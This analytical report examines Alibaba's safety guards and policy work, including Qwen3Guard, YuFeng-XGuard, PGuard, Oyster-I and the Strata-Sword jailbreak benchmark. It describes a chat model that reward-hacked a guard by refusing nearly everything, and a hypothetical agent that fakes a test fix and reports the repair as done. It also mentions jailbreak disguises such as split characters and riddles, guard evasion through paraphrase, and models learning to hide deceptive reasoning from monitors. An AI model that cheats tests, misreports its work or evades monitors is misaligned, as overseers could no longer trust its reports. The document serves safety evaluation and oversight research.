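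- **Jailbreak:** attempts to override a model's instructions. This category applies to inputs only, and the guard classifies the resulting answer by whatever harm it contains.

The guard also gives each text one of three labels. "Unsafe" means harmful in most situations, "safe" means harmless in most situations, and "controversial" means that whether the text is harmful depends on the context or that reasonable operators would disagree. An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

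### One request, two guards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to read her partner's private messages without his knowledge. The application puts her request into a template for Gen that also contains the task, the three labels, the list of categories and the required output format. Gen is a Qwen3 chat model with further training, so it replies in text, with the label on one line and the category on another. Here they should be "unsafe" and "non-violent illegal acts". Gen doesn't block anything itself, so the application determines what happens next.

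If the application lets the request through, the chatbot responds and Gen checks the exchange again. This time Gen also adds a line recording whether the chatbot refused, so an operator can tell a refusal from a careful answer.

With Stream, the application sends the request to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. Stream is also built on Qwen3, but it has two small classifiers attached to its final layer, one for requests and one for answers. At each token, that layer produces a list of numbers representing the text so far, and a classifier converts the list into probabilities for the three labels and for the categories. The request classifier scores the request at its last token. If the conversation continues, the answer classifier scores every token the chatbot writes.

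Stream flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are unsafe or controversial, so that a single odd word does not end a conversation. For example, if a chatbot opens with harmless remarks about trust and then starts to explain how to install spying software, Stream should flag the answer around that point, and the application can cut it off while the user is still reading the opening remarks.

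Training Stream required a label for every token, which would be slow and unreliable work for people, so the team automated it. For each point in a harmful answer, several language models wrote possible continuations, and Gen judged each completed text. If Gen rated at least 85% of these texts unsafe or controversial, a larger Qwen model judged the text up to that point, without guessing what might follow. The first token flagged by both checks marked the start of the harmful part.

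Annotators marked the sentence where each of 813 answers first became harmful, to test whether Stream flagged harm in time. Stream's first flag fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Because it checks only part of the text, Stream is about two points less accurate than Gen on average. Gen would be much slower at checking an answer as it is generated, because it would have to reprocess the whole answer each time the chatbot added a chunk.

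### How the team made the training data

Alibaba trained Gen on 1.19 million samples, about 41% of them prompts and 59% responses. Chinese made up 27% of the data and English 22%. People labelled some of the samples, and language models wrote and labelled many of the others.

To create prompts, the team broke the policy into fine-grained topics, collected a few seed examples for each, and had language models write more, using keywords to vary them. It also paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

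Harmful answers were harder to obtain because chat models usually refuse to write them, so the team used base models, which have not yet been trained to be polite and cautious. It also collected responses from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Several Qwen models then voted on each label. On a set that people had labelled, these votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 (explained below). Finally, the team used a model to translate the material into 15 more languages.

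Few samples were clearly controversial, so the team used disagreement between models to find them. It noticed that the mix of training data changes a guard's tolerance. Doubling the share of safe examples made the guard more permissive, and it began to pass borderline texts that it had previously flagged. The team used this effect in four steps:

1. It split the data into halves, A and B.
2. On half A it trained two guards with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, which gave one strict guard and one loose guard.
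3. Both guards labelled half B. Where they disagreed, the text became controversial.
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The paper is inconsistent about which mix produced which guard. Zhao and colleagues first say that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive, but then say they trained the strict guard with extra safe examples and the loose guard with extra unsafe ones. These can't both be right unless something else in the procedure reversed the effect. Zhao and colleagues most likely swapped the two descriptions by mistake. The inconsistency doesn't affect the labels, since a disagreement counts whichever guard is the strict one, but anyone repeating the work would have to test both mixes.

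"Controversial" texts are therefore those whose label changes when the training mix changes, not texts that a panel of people debated. Their labels may change because people disagree about them or because they are hard for the guard to classify.

### How the average of 90.0 came about

Guard developers usually report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flagged. F1 stays low if either is low. A guard that flags everything has perfect recall, but its poor precision lowers its F1.

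On seven English tests of prompts, Zhao and colleagues report an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8B Gen model, three points above the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. To calculate it, they took the better of the two modes on each test:

| Test | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | Better mode | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
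| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.3** | **90.0** | **87.0** |

An operator who uses only one mode would get an average of about 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below PolyGuard's. The paper states its method in a note under the table, but the comparison still gives Qwen3Guard two attempts at each test and the other models one.

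There is a reasonable case for the method, because the tests follow different rules. A prompt that counts as harmful in Aegis may be acceptable in OpenAI's set. An operator who knows its own rules can choose the mode that suits them, which a guard with only two labels does not allow. But the operator has to choose before seeing the results, whereas Zhao and colleagues chose afterwards, so an operator could score 90.0 at most.

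The Qwen team also trained a two-label 4B version, without the "controversial" label, and its seven scores average 85.8. The matching version with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. The label did not make the guard better at recognising harm overall, and the gain came from being able to switch modes.

Qwen3Guard's lead over its rivals is more reliable on answers than on prompts. The 8B model, kept in a single mode, averages 83.6 (strict) or 82.4 (loose) on seven English tests of answers, compared with 79.9 for the best rival, WildGuard-7B. Answers are probably easier to agree on because the harm is in the text itself and nobody has to guess what a user intended.

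The gap between Qwen3Guard and the other guards is widest on politics. The team built its own Chinese test of politically sensitive material, with 1,412 prompts, and counted 862 of them as harmful. The 8B model scored 88.6 in strict mode. PolyGuard scored 48.3 and the other six guards scored below 20, probably because their developers never trained them to treat such prompts as harmful. In loose mode Qwen3Guard fell to 72.3, which suggests that it rated many of the harmful prompts as only controversial.

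The written policy's political category covers only deliberate falsehoods, but Gen's instructions give only the category's name. What Gen flags as political therefore depends on its training examples, which are not described in enough detail to show whether they fit that definition.

### The guard as a training signal and as a live filter

The team also used the guard to make a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, safer, and tested the results on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. A much larger Qwen model and WildGuard, a guard from another developer, judged the responses. The team did not use Qwen3Guard as a judge because a model trained to pass a guard's checks would naturally score well with it.

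In one experiment, Gen supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The simplest reward was 1 if Gen rated both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The chat model learned to hack this reward by refusing nearly everything, since a refusal is always safe. In tests with its written reasoning switched off, training raised its refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%, and the share of its responses that the larger Qwen model rated safe from 47.5% to 99.7%.

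The team then added a model that scores helpfulness. An ordinary safe answer received its helpfulness score, a refusal received at most −5, and an unsafe response at most −10. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and 86.5% of responses were safe according to the Qwen marker, or 98.1% according to WildGuard. But with reasoning switched on, the model's score on GPQA, a difficult knowledge test, fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

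In the other experiment, Stream filtered the chat model's output live, and the model's parameters stayed the same. The team connected Stream to CARE, a system that rolls the response back a short way when a guard flags the text, prompts the model to reconsider, and lets it try again, up to five times. Without reasoning, the share of responses that the Qwen marker rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited an average of 70 extra tokens. With reasoning, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the average wait was 101 extra tokens. The marker also rated the answers as better written than before.

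The filter is much easier to reverse than retraining, and operators can add it to models they cannot retrain. But by the Qwen marker's count, 28% of the reasoning version's responses were still unsafe after filtering. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the figure for ordinary traffic would be far lower.

### What outsiders found in 2026

Outsiders generally found Qwen3Guard to be among the stronger open guards, but it raised many false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) compared guards on 72,229 items from public benchmarks in six languages, and the 4B Gen model had the best F1. The paper's own guard came within a point of it on all four overall measures while flagging 9.8% of harmless prompts, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival product, but a high false alarm rate is consistent with the strict mode's low scores on the more permissive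 tests above.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper from another rival developer, compared fifteen guard models on the same tests. All three sizes of Qwen3Guard-Gen ranked above Meta's Llama Guard models, including one with 12 billion parameters.

Qwen3Guard did worse in *CorrectGuard* (2026), a study of guards on security datasets, where its 8B model gave the right verdict 68% of the time. The researchers then trained a second model to predict whether the guard's verdict was right, and its predictions were correct 78.9% of the time. The guard's mistakes therefore follow patterns that another model can learn, and an attacker could presumably learn some of them too.

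*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most useful independent test, covers reasoning text as well as prompts and answers. It tested 18 guards on 1,993 Chinese and English prompts and on 5,000 sets of reasoning and answers that four models wrote in response. Qwen3Guard's 8B model scored 88.4 on prompts, 83.6 on answers and 75.7 on reasoning. Reasoning can be harmful even when the answer is not. In one example, a user asks how to get mace past airport security, and the model refuses, but its reasoning already contains ways to hide the mace.

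Researchers also use Qwen3Guard to measure the safety of other models. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) examined it as one of three specialised guards for judging Arabic models' answers to 8,270 harmful prompts, each in six varieties of Arabic. They first checked the guards against human judgments. Without that step, a guard's systematic errors would distort the safety scores of every model it judges.

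### Alibaba's later guards

AAIG, Alibaba's technical laboratory for AI governance, released a second family of guards in January 2026. The title page of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives Alibaba-AAIG as the author, so the family comes from the governance laboratory and not from the Qwen team, although both of its models, with 8 and 0.6 billion parameters, are built on Qwen3. (AAIG's Oyster-I, by contrast, trains the chatbot itself to give better answers to risky questions.)

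YuFeng-XGuard sorts text into 28 risk categories under nine headings. AAIG took the categories from S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark, and trained the guard on 2.8 million samples. The guard's first token names the category, and the probability of that token is its confidence. An operator can set a different threshold for each category, for instance blocking weapons content at 40% confidence and medical advice only at 90%. The guard can also go on to explain why it flagged a text if a moderator wants to know.

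Operators can also change the rules without retraining the guard, by writing a new category, or a wider or narrower version of an old one, into its instructions. In a test with new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, the guard scored an F1 of 0.91. Widening and narrowing existing categories worked less well, with an F1 of 0.75 and a precision of 0.65, meaning about a third of its flags were wrong.

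When AAIG compared its guard with Qwen3Guard, it used one Qwen3Guard mode for each average, which the Qwen team had not done. Across ten prompt tests, Qwen3Guard's 8B model averaged 78.1 in loose mode and 77.7 in strict mode, both below PolyGuard's 79.4. This supports the calculation above, although the two sets of tests only partly overlap.

YuFeng-XGuard had the highest average, 82.8, but two of the ten tests account for its lead over PolyGuard. One measures excessive refusal, where YuFeng-XGuard has a real advantage, scoring 41.9 to PolyGuard's 10.3. The other is S-Eval, which supplied YuFeng-XGuard's categories and much of its training data. Without those two tests, PolyGuard averages 87.2 and YuFeng-XGuard 86.7.

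Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards on reasoning text, and YuFeng-XGuard's 8B model scored highest, at 84.3. The harmful prompts in the test also came from S-Eval, which may have helped the model. When each guard was asked to point to the words that justified its verdict, YuFeng-XGuard again scored highest, but below 15 out of 100, so its explanations may be less useful to a moderator than they look.

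In November 2026 AAIG published *PGuard*, which works inside the chatbot. As the chatbot processes text, each of its layers produces numbers that represent what it has read and written so far. PGuard collects these numbers from selected layers, weights them at each token and turns them into risk scores, without changing what the chatbot writes. One version scores each token on its own, while others keep a running memory so they can detect harm that builds up over several sentences.

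Because the chatbot has already done most of the calculation, PGuard added 0.82% to 2.26% to the running time of a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. With a smaller Qwen model, it averaged an F1 of 0.836 on text prompts, close to the scores of separate guard models. It also handles images. Its 29 categories, adapted from YuFeng-XGuard's, include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operator can have PGuard check all traffic and send only the flagged part to a slower guard for review.

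### Judging what agents do

Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard and PGuard all judge conversations. *HASTE* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from attack, describes Qwen3Guard as a classifier of prompts and responses rather than a guard for tool use. An agent guard has a different job, which *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) defines as judging a whole series of steps in light of the task. For example, it should catch a step that sends a secret key to an unauthorised outside service.

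AgentDoG is a guard built for agents. Its developers' paper, *AgentDoG 1.5*, reports Qwen3Guard's scores on two sets of agent runs. Qwen3Guard found 5.6% of the unsafe runs in R-Judge and 0.4% of those in ATBench, where its F1 was 0.8 out of 100. An earlier AgentDoG model scored 92.7 on R-Judge and 71.1 on ATBench.

The test may not have been ideal for the text guards. The original *AgentDoG* (2026) split each run into single exchanges, sent them to the guard one by one, and counted the run as unsafe if any of them was flagged. A run that is dangerous only because of how its steps combine would look harmless when split up this way. But Llama Guard 4, also a content guard, scored 63.2 and 41.7, so the format cannot explain all of Qwen3Guard's failure.

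The earlier AgentDoG model was built on Qwen3-4B, from the same family as Qwen3Guard, so a small Qwen model can evidently learn to judge actions if its training data contains actions and suitable labels. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, labels an action unsafe if it follows a harmful or planted instruction, relies on compromised information, goes beyond what the agent was authorised to do, or materially advances a harmful plan. None of Qwen3Guard's nine categories covers exceeding authorisation, the criterion that matters most for loss of control.

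### The four questions

Qwen3Guard's categories mostly cover hazards that come from the user rather than from the system itself. They describe things that a person might ask for, or text that might hurt a reader. The guard can also catch a chatbot that produces hate speech unprompted, but it has no category for a system that exceeds its instructions or resists correction.

Qwen3Guard screens words rather than actions. Qwen3Guard-Gen would process an agent's command to delete a database, since the command is also text, but the AgentDoG results suggest that it would seldom flag it.

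**Would it hold if the model did not cooperate?** Qwen3Guard would hold to some extent because, as a separate guard, it keeps checking whether or not the chatbot cooperates. But an uncooperative chatbot could try the same tricks as a human attacker to get harmful text past it, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrase and disguised wording may work. PGuard would be harder to fool with wording because it looks at the chatbot's internal numbers. But it depends on the chatbot representing harm the way it did when AAIG trained the guard, and further training of the chatbot could change that. Neither guard offers any protection when someone downloads an open Qwen model and runs it without one.

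A flag from Qwen3Guard can stop a chatbot's answer, and the Stream version is especially good for this because it can interrupt mid-sentence. The application's operator decides whether a flag leads to a block, a warning or nothing. The technical report does not connect Qwen3Guard's results to Alibaba's decisions about releasing or withdrawing models.

Qwen3Guard is therefore a good safeguard against harmful content and a useful one against misuse, but in its present form it has little bearing on loss of control.

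### Could it detect deceptive reasoning?

Qwen3Guard's ability to check reasoning text might be more relevant to loss of control, because a model planning to mislead people might reveal the plan in its reasoning before it acts. On the Qwen team's own test of reasoning text, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard scored 84.0, compared with 81.1 for the best earlier guard model.

But annotators labelled that text for harmful content, and a deceptive plan may not contain any. The invented software-repair agent might write: "The test only checks that the file exists. I'll create an empty file and report that the repair is done." That plan contains no violence, crime or private data. The "unethical acts" category is broad enough to include dishonesty, but its definition gives examples like hate speech and defamation.

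A guard for deception would need its own labels, such as cheating on a test, hiding an action from the user, or avoiding a monitor. It would also need more information than Gen receives. A lie is a mismatch between what an agent did and what it reported, so the guard would need the task and the agent's permissions, commands and final report.

Training data would be the harder problem. A bomb recipe is easy to recognize, but nobody can tell from the agent's reasoning alone whether it misunderstood the test or meant to cheat. The Qwen team got its harmful text by asking base models for it. It could also ask a model to play a deceiver, but the guard might then learn to detect unconvincing imitations of deception. A better source would be training runs with known loopholes, where engineers can verify afterwards what the agent did. The thousands of checks for reward hacking that Qwen3.7-Max made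 in May 2026 might contain usable examples, if people confirmed them.

Part of the team's method could carry over to agents. To label tokens for Stream, the team generated many continuations from each point in a text and counted how many became harmful. Engineers could similarly restart an agent in a sandbox from each step of a run and count how many restarts ended in a violation. This would take a lot of compute, but engineers would have evidence of what tended to happen after each step and wouldn't have to guess at the agent's intent.

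As an easier first experiment, an operator could give YuFeng-XGuard a rule against reasoning that plans to hide something from the user, then measure how often the guard applied it correctly. The main risk is false alarms, because agents take so many steps. Qwen3.8-Max made 10,000 or more software calls in its 60-hour chip-design run. A guard that wrongly flagged 1% of them would have raised at least 100 false alarms, or more than one an hour.

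The team's own reinforcement learning experiment is a further obstacle to using the guard to detect deception. It rewarded Qwen3-4B only when the guard rated both its reasoning and its answer safe, which gave the model an incentive to write reasoning that the guard would pass. That is reasonable for harmful content, because the text itself is harmful. But text is only evidence of deception, and a model trained in the same way could learn to leave that evidence out, like the system described earlier that hid its plans and kept cheating. To detect deception with the guard, Alibaba would have to keep the guard's verdicts on reasoning out of the training reward.

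## Alibaba's AI governance researchers: AAIG and AliResearch

AAIG, the laboratory behind YuFeng-XGuard and PGuard, began as the AI Governance and Sustainable Development Laboratory. AliResearch, Alibaba's policy research institute, has a separate AI Governance Center, and people often confuse the two because of their names. AAIG's engineers build and test models, while the center's researchers write about how governments and companies should regulate AI.

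### A laboratory and a policy institute

Alibaba announced AAIG on 13 July 2021, according to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021). This was more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and the company had its shopping platforms in mind. Hong Kong broker uSMART's report of the announcement, *阏裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, lists the aims as building trust in the digital economy, punishing conduct that harms merchants and users, encouraging innovation and keeping the platform economy healthy. Harmful conduct probably meant things like counterfeit goods and fraudulent sellers.

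The laboratory already had a product called Green Net that detects risky content. uSMART reports that Green Net ran in more than 200 applications inside and outside Alibaba and had served over 10,000 business customers. Synced's English version describes the researchers as "tackling over 200 AI applications", which makes the uses of one content filter sound like a broad research programme.

The announcement also listed research topics beyond filtering, including the fairness and explainability of algorithms, adversarial learning (how attackers fool models and how to stop them) and reinforcement learning with several agents. A month earlier, AAIG and Tsinghua University had released a platform for comparing attacks on AI models with defences against them.

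Synced puts the laboratory's staff at 120 researchers, and uSMART puts it at more than a hundred algorithm engineers. Neither identifies the laboratory's director or its place in the company's hierarchy. AAIG was still publishing under that name in November 2026.

Fu Hongyu directs AliResearch's AI Governance Center and its Data Economy Center, according to a University of Hong Kong (HKU) biography. He is also head researcher of Alibaba's ethics committee, which links the AI Governance Center to the company's own rules. The biography does not include the center's founding date or staff size. Fu's articles cover transparency, impact assessment and "agile" regulation, which adapts as the technology changes. He also helped write an experts' draft of a Chinese AI law, which gives him a way to reach legislators, while AAIG affects users through the models and filters it builds.

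### How Oyster-I works

AAIG's most ambitious published work on chatbots is Oyster-I, a model it trained to handle risky questions without simply refusing them. *Oyster-I* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks where to download a cracked copy of Photoshop less than 48 hours before a thesis defence. A typical safety-trained model replies that it can't help, which is safe, but the student still needs to edit images and may turn to a worse source. A better answer would decline to help with the piracy and suggest free image editors.

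The researchers describe the conversation as a Stackelberg game, a type of game from economics in which one player moves first and the other reacts. The model is the leader and commits to an answer. The user is the follower, who may be satisfied, try again with a trick, or leave for a less careful chatbot. The model has to estimate from the question and its context whether the user is harmless, asking about something sensitive, or malicious.

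The model's payoff has three parts: a gain if the user wants to come back, a loss if the answer is harmful, and the cost of the computing. Duan and colleagues treat the cost as constant and drop it, which leaves what they call the constructive score:

constructive score = α × retention − β × risk

Retention is the user's willingness to use the model again, from 0 to 1, and risk is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The weights are α = 1 and β = 2. A safe answer that fully satisfies the user scores 1, and a safe refusal that leaves the user unwilling to use the model again scores 0. An unsafe answer that fully satisfies the user scores 1 − 2 = −1. Duan and colleagues call the best available answer, which is both safe and useful, the "pearl point".

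The game contributes less to the method than its prominence suggests. In a full Stackelberg analysis, the leader would work out each type of user's best reply and choose its move accordingly. The method instead replaces the user's reply with a single estimate of satisfaction and searches for the answer with the highest score.

To make that search manageable, the team split the model's reasoning into four steps:

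1. Work out what the user needs.
2. Judge the intent behind any risk, for example whether the user is asking for information or giving a harmful instruction.
3. Choose the safety rules that apply.
4. Decide on a strategy for the answer.

A harmless question skips the second and third steps. The strategy consists of short written instructions, such as "maintain an empathetic tone" or "refuse unsafe requests explicitly".

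The team improved these strategies with a procedure it named linguistic backpropagation, which revises them in response to feedback that includes written comments. Ordinary backpropagation passes a numerical error back through a network to adjust its parameters. In the team's procedure, a language model first checks the draft answer for safety, scores it and suggests corrections, and the procedure may then revise any strategy. A second check scores politeness, willingness to help, completeness, coherence and detail from −1 to +1 each. The bare refusal to the student gets 0, −1, −1, 0 and −1, a total of −3, which becomes 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

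After the satisfaction check, the procedure may change only the satisfaction strategies. The safety strategies stay fixed, so the model can't become more pleasant by dropping a safety rule. Each round changes at most two strategies.

In one of the paper's examples, a food manufacturer asks what to add to make customers keep coming back. The first draft recommends engineered blends of sugar, salt and fat that customers will crave. After the safety check, the answer becomes a curt instruction to run the business legally. After the satisfaction check, it becomes a page of useful advice on flavour, texture and honest sourcing.

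The team then paired better answers with worse ones and trained models to prefer the better answers and the reasoning behind them. The training data had 33,170 samples. The main version started from Qwen3-14B, an ordinary Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

### Oyster-I's results

Duan and colleagues wrote the Constructive Benchmark to measure the constructive score. It has 383 questions in Chinese, of which 101 are harmless, 182 are risky but come from people who mean no harm, and 100 are deliberate attacks. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, and human annotators judged the answers separately. The annotators imagined themselves as the user described in each entry and rated how willing they would be to use the model being tested again.

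| Judge | Model | Safety | Retention | Constructive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Qwen3-14B | 0.9189 | 0.6346 | 0.4754 |
| QwQ-32B | Oyster-I | 0.9790 | 0.6048 | 0.5627 |
| QwQ-32B | GPT-5 | 0.9373 | 0.7328 | 0.6075 |
| People | Qwen3-14B | 0.8303 | 0.6588 | 0.3194 |
| People | Oyster-I | 0.9504 | 0.5997 | 0.5004 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.8903 | 0.7198 | 0.5004 |

The abstract reports scores of 0.5627 for Oyster-I and 0.6075 for OpenAI's GPT-5, both given by the Alibaba judge, QwQ-32B. People rated the two models equal. QwQ-32B scored both models higher than people did, by a larger margin for GPT-5, even though it had helped to prepare Oyster-I's training data.

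The tie depends on the penalty for unsafe answers. Human raters judged about 11% of GPT-5's answers unsafe and about 5% of Oyster-I's, so the scores are 0.72 − 2 × 0.11 and 0.60 − 2 × 0.05, both 0.50. GPT-5 would score higher with a penalty below 2 and Oyster-I with one above 2, so a company's ranking could depend on how harmful it considers unsafe answers. Duan and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 10 and chose 2 partly because it separated the models well.

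GPT-5 falls behind mostly on the deliberate attacks, where people rated 73% of its answers safe, compared with 90% of Oyster-I's. The benchmark weights its three risk levels equally, so those 100 attacks make up a third of the score.

The paper's main safety score for Oyster-I, 82.31, also relies on the laboratory's own tests. It averages the constructive score multiplied by 100, the result on AAIG's jailbreak test Strata-Sword, and the mean of four public benchmarks. Oyster-I gained 3.4 points over Qwen3-14B on the public benchmarks, from 94.73 to 98.12, and 8.7 and 16.2 points on AAIG's own two tests. Qwen3-14B's high score on the public benchmarks left little room for improvement, so the larger gains on AAIG's tests may be real, but independent researchers would have to confirm them.

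Duan and colleagues report that Oyster-I's average score for general ability rose from its predecessor's 82.75 to 84.20. The rise comes from one coding test, the original HumanEval, on which the predecessor, Qwen3-14B, scored 70.12. Qwen3-14B scored 92.07 on an extended, harder version of the test, which suggests a fault in the first measurement. Without the original HumanEval, the averages would be about 84.6 for Qwen3-14B and 84.5 for Oyster-I. Oyster-I did get worse at commonsense reasoning, with its score on one test falling from 84.44 to 74.69.

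The researchers also report that Oyster-I is sometimes too cautious and sometimes steers users unnecessarily. They suspect that training on preferences may lead it to put pleasing people ahead of safety. Most of the benchmark's exchanges last a single turn, so it can't measure whether the model leads a distressed person towards help during an hour-long conversation.

### What Oyster-I assumes about the model

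Oyster-I addresses content and misuse, by design. In its game, the user is the uncertain party. The researchers set the model's payoff according to the company's interests, such as keeping users and avoiding fines. The game doesn't cover a model that has picked up some other aim in training, which is the case that matters for loss of control.

The safeguard also depends on the model applying the safety rules itself, which Oyster-I does in reasoning that it writes before its answer. Duan and colleagues describe this reasoning as interpretable and auditable, and a record of which rule the model chose would help an engineer trace a bad answer. But the training rewards reasoning that comes before highly rated answers, and the human raters judged only the answers. So a model could learn to write a tidy risk analysis that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

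Still, the rule that protects the safety strategies could be useful for agents. An engineer could keep the instructions about permissions unchanged, such as which machines an agent may access, and let feedback revise only the instructions for doing the task. The agent could then get better at repairing software without loosening its own limits. This would require evaluators that check the agent's commands against its permissions, and it would still fail if the agent ignored its instructions. Duan and colleagues list agents as future work, including conflicts over permissions and the risks of complex system commands.

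### Strata-Sword, the laboratory's own jailbreak test

Oyster-I scored 92.54 on Strata-Sword, against 76.31 for Qwen3-14B and 95.84 for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Strata-Sword*, describe how AAIG built the test. The team started with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, translated them into Chinese, and disguised them in various ways to make 700 prompts. It sorted these by how much reasoning a model needs to see what the user is really after:

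- **Level 1** contains direct requests with no disguise.
- **Level 2** adds one light disguise, such as scrambled word order or an innocent-sounding scenario.
- **Level 3** combines disguises, spreads the request over several turns, or hides it in a task that takes real work to decode.

Some of the Level 3 disguises work only in Chinese. They split characters into their components, or use the conventions of lantern riddles and acrostic poems. Strata-Sword's most useful contribution is testing for these disguises, which English-language tests would miss. Duan and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, withstood 85.5% of the hardest English prompts but only 66% of the hardest Chinese ones. The Qwen3 models refused 98% to 99% of the direct requests but withstood only 30% to 34% of the hardest prompts in English.

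The levels don't rank difficulty equally well for every model. The Chinese attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, succeeded 73% of the time at Level 1, 51% at Level 2 and 76% at Level 3. A light disguise may have confused this weak model enough that it failed to produce the harmful answer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model failing Level 1 may not share human values, and that one passing all three levels can cope with risk in real and complex settings. Failing Level 1 is a plausible warning sign, but the second claim goes too far. All 700 prompts are harmful, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The test also can't distinguish a model that cares about avoiding harm from one that has learned which requests to refuse.

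Many of the same people wrote the test and trained Oyster-I, whose training data included 2,200 jailbreak samples. If those samples used the same disguises as the test, Oyster-I's score would overstate its resistance to new disguises.

### What AAIG's recent papers cover

AAIG published Strata-Sword and Oyster-I in September 2025, YuFeng-XGuard in January 2026 and PGuard in November 2026. These four papers are only part of the laboratory's work, but they indicate its priorities. The count below groups the papers by the hazards in their main experiments, and a paper can fall under more than one heading.

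- **Content risk: three papers.** Oyster-I, YuFeng-XGuard and PGuard all deal with text that could harm a reader, whatever the user intended.
- **Misuse risk: four papers.** All four include people who deliberately ask for harmful material, and Strata-Sword tests nothing else.
- **Agent security: none.** No paper's main experiments test whether attackers can hijack an agent through its tools or the web pages it reads.
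- **A model acting against its developers' intent: none.** No paper's main experiments test for deception, reward hacking or resistance to shutdown.

A single paper outside this group could change either zero, so the count doesn't prove that AAIG has never studied agents. It does show that the laboratory's main releases over 14 months stayed close to the work Green Net was doing in 2021. *YuFeng XGuard Reason 8B* describes the larger YuFeng-XGuard model as a guard for content safety, with defence against attack instructions as one of its strengths.

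The limitations the laboratory acknowledges follow the same pattern. *YuFeng-XGuard* lists new kinds of attack, social biases in the training data and in the models that labelled it, local laws that the standard categories don't fit, and operators who write unclear rules. All of these concern text classification, although Duan and colleagues had set out their plans for agents four months earlier.

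PGuard comes closest to the control problem because it reads a model's internal numbers. AAIG could use this method to look for signs that an agent is hiding a step from its user, though a detector like this would face the same shortage of training examples as a text guard for deception.

### Loss of control in the policy papers

Alibaba's policy writers have written about loss of control more directly than its laboratory has. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and China's Approach"; Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest treatment. It is a draft for public comment from Alibaba and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Two of its four authors, Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming, worked for Alibaba Group, and AliResearch had previously published an article by Gu on American AI policy.

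The authors call preventing loss of control and misuse the most central international issue in advanced AI. They define loss-of-control risk as the risk that technical defects cause AI to go out of control, at any point from development to use. They warn that if people connect models to the physical world before fully understanding them, the results could be unforeseeable, impossible to trace and even catastrophic. They give self-driving cars and robots as examples.

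The phrase "technical defects" makes this definition too narrow because it leaves out reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat although its training works as designed. The authors mention similar behaviour elsewhere, noting that some leading experts want red lines for AI systems, including one for systems that begin to deceive people. They add that science has to advance before anyone can settle the scope of such lines or enforce them.

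They propose two ways to get that science. One is a United Nations panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. The other is joint basic research into where AI risks come from. They also recommend international channels for sharing information about AI risks and coordinating emergency responses, which would help if a system escaped from its developer in one country and spread to machines in another.

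The UN General Assembly has since acted on the first proposal by adopting terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a World Internet Conference report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Many people had called for such a panel, so this is not evidence that the Alibaba draft influenced the UN.

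### "Not developing is the greatest risk"

Gu and colleagues also argue that regulators shouldn't treat possible risks as though they had already arrived, because early rules could discourage the industry. They expect technical progress and industrial growth to solve the problems the technology creates, and they end by calling a lack of development the greatest danger.

This argument works for some risks. Better models can invent fewer facts, and better detection tools can catch more forged videos. And rules written before anyone understands a technology can miss the real dangers. But greater ability may make loss of control more likely, because a more capable agent can find more ways around its limits. In that case development helps only if some of the effort goes into control.

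The case for patience also depended on the state of the technology in 2024. The authors described generative AI as tools on their way to becoming products, used mostly for office work and search. Two years later, Alibaba advertised a month-long training run with "zero participation" by people. If rules should follow real capabilities, as the authors argue, regulators now have more reason to act than they did in 2024.

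Alibaba also had a commercial interest in the advice. The draft includes a box praising the company's models as an example of China's competitiveness, and it credits Alibaba Cloud and other large providers with making AI computing affordable. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is the view of a company that the rules would bind.

### Other policy reports

Fu's reports for AliResearch include *AI Security as a Global Public Good*, according to HKU. In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone, including people who didn't pay for it, such as a lighthouse or clean air. Companies tend to provide too little of these goods because they can't charge for all the benefit. This is a good reason to fund research on AI control jointly, because a method for stopping a runaway agent would protect Alibaba, its competitors, and all their customers.

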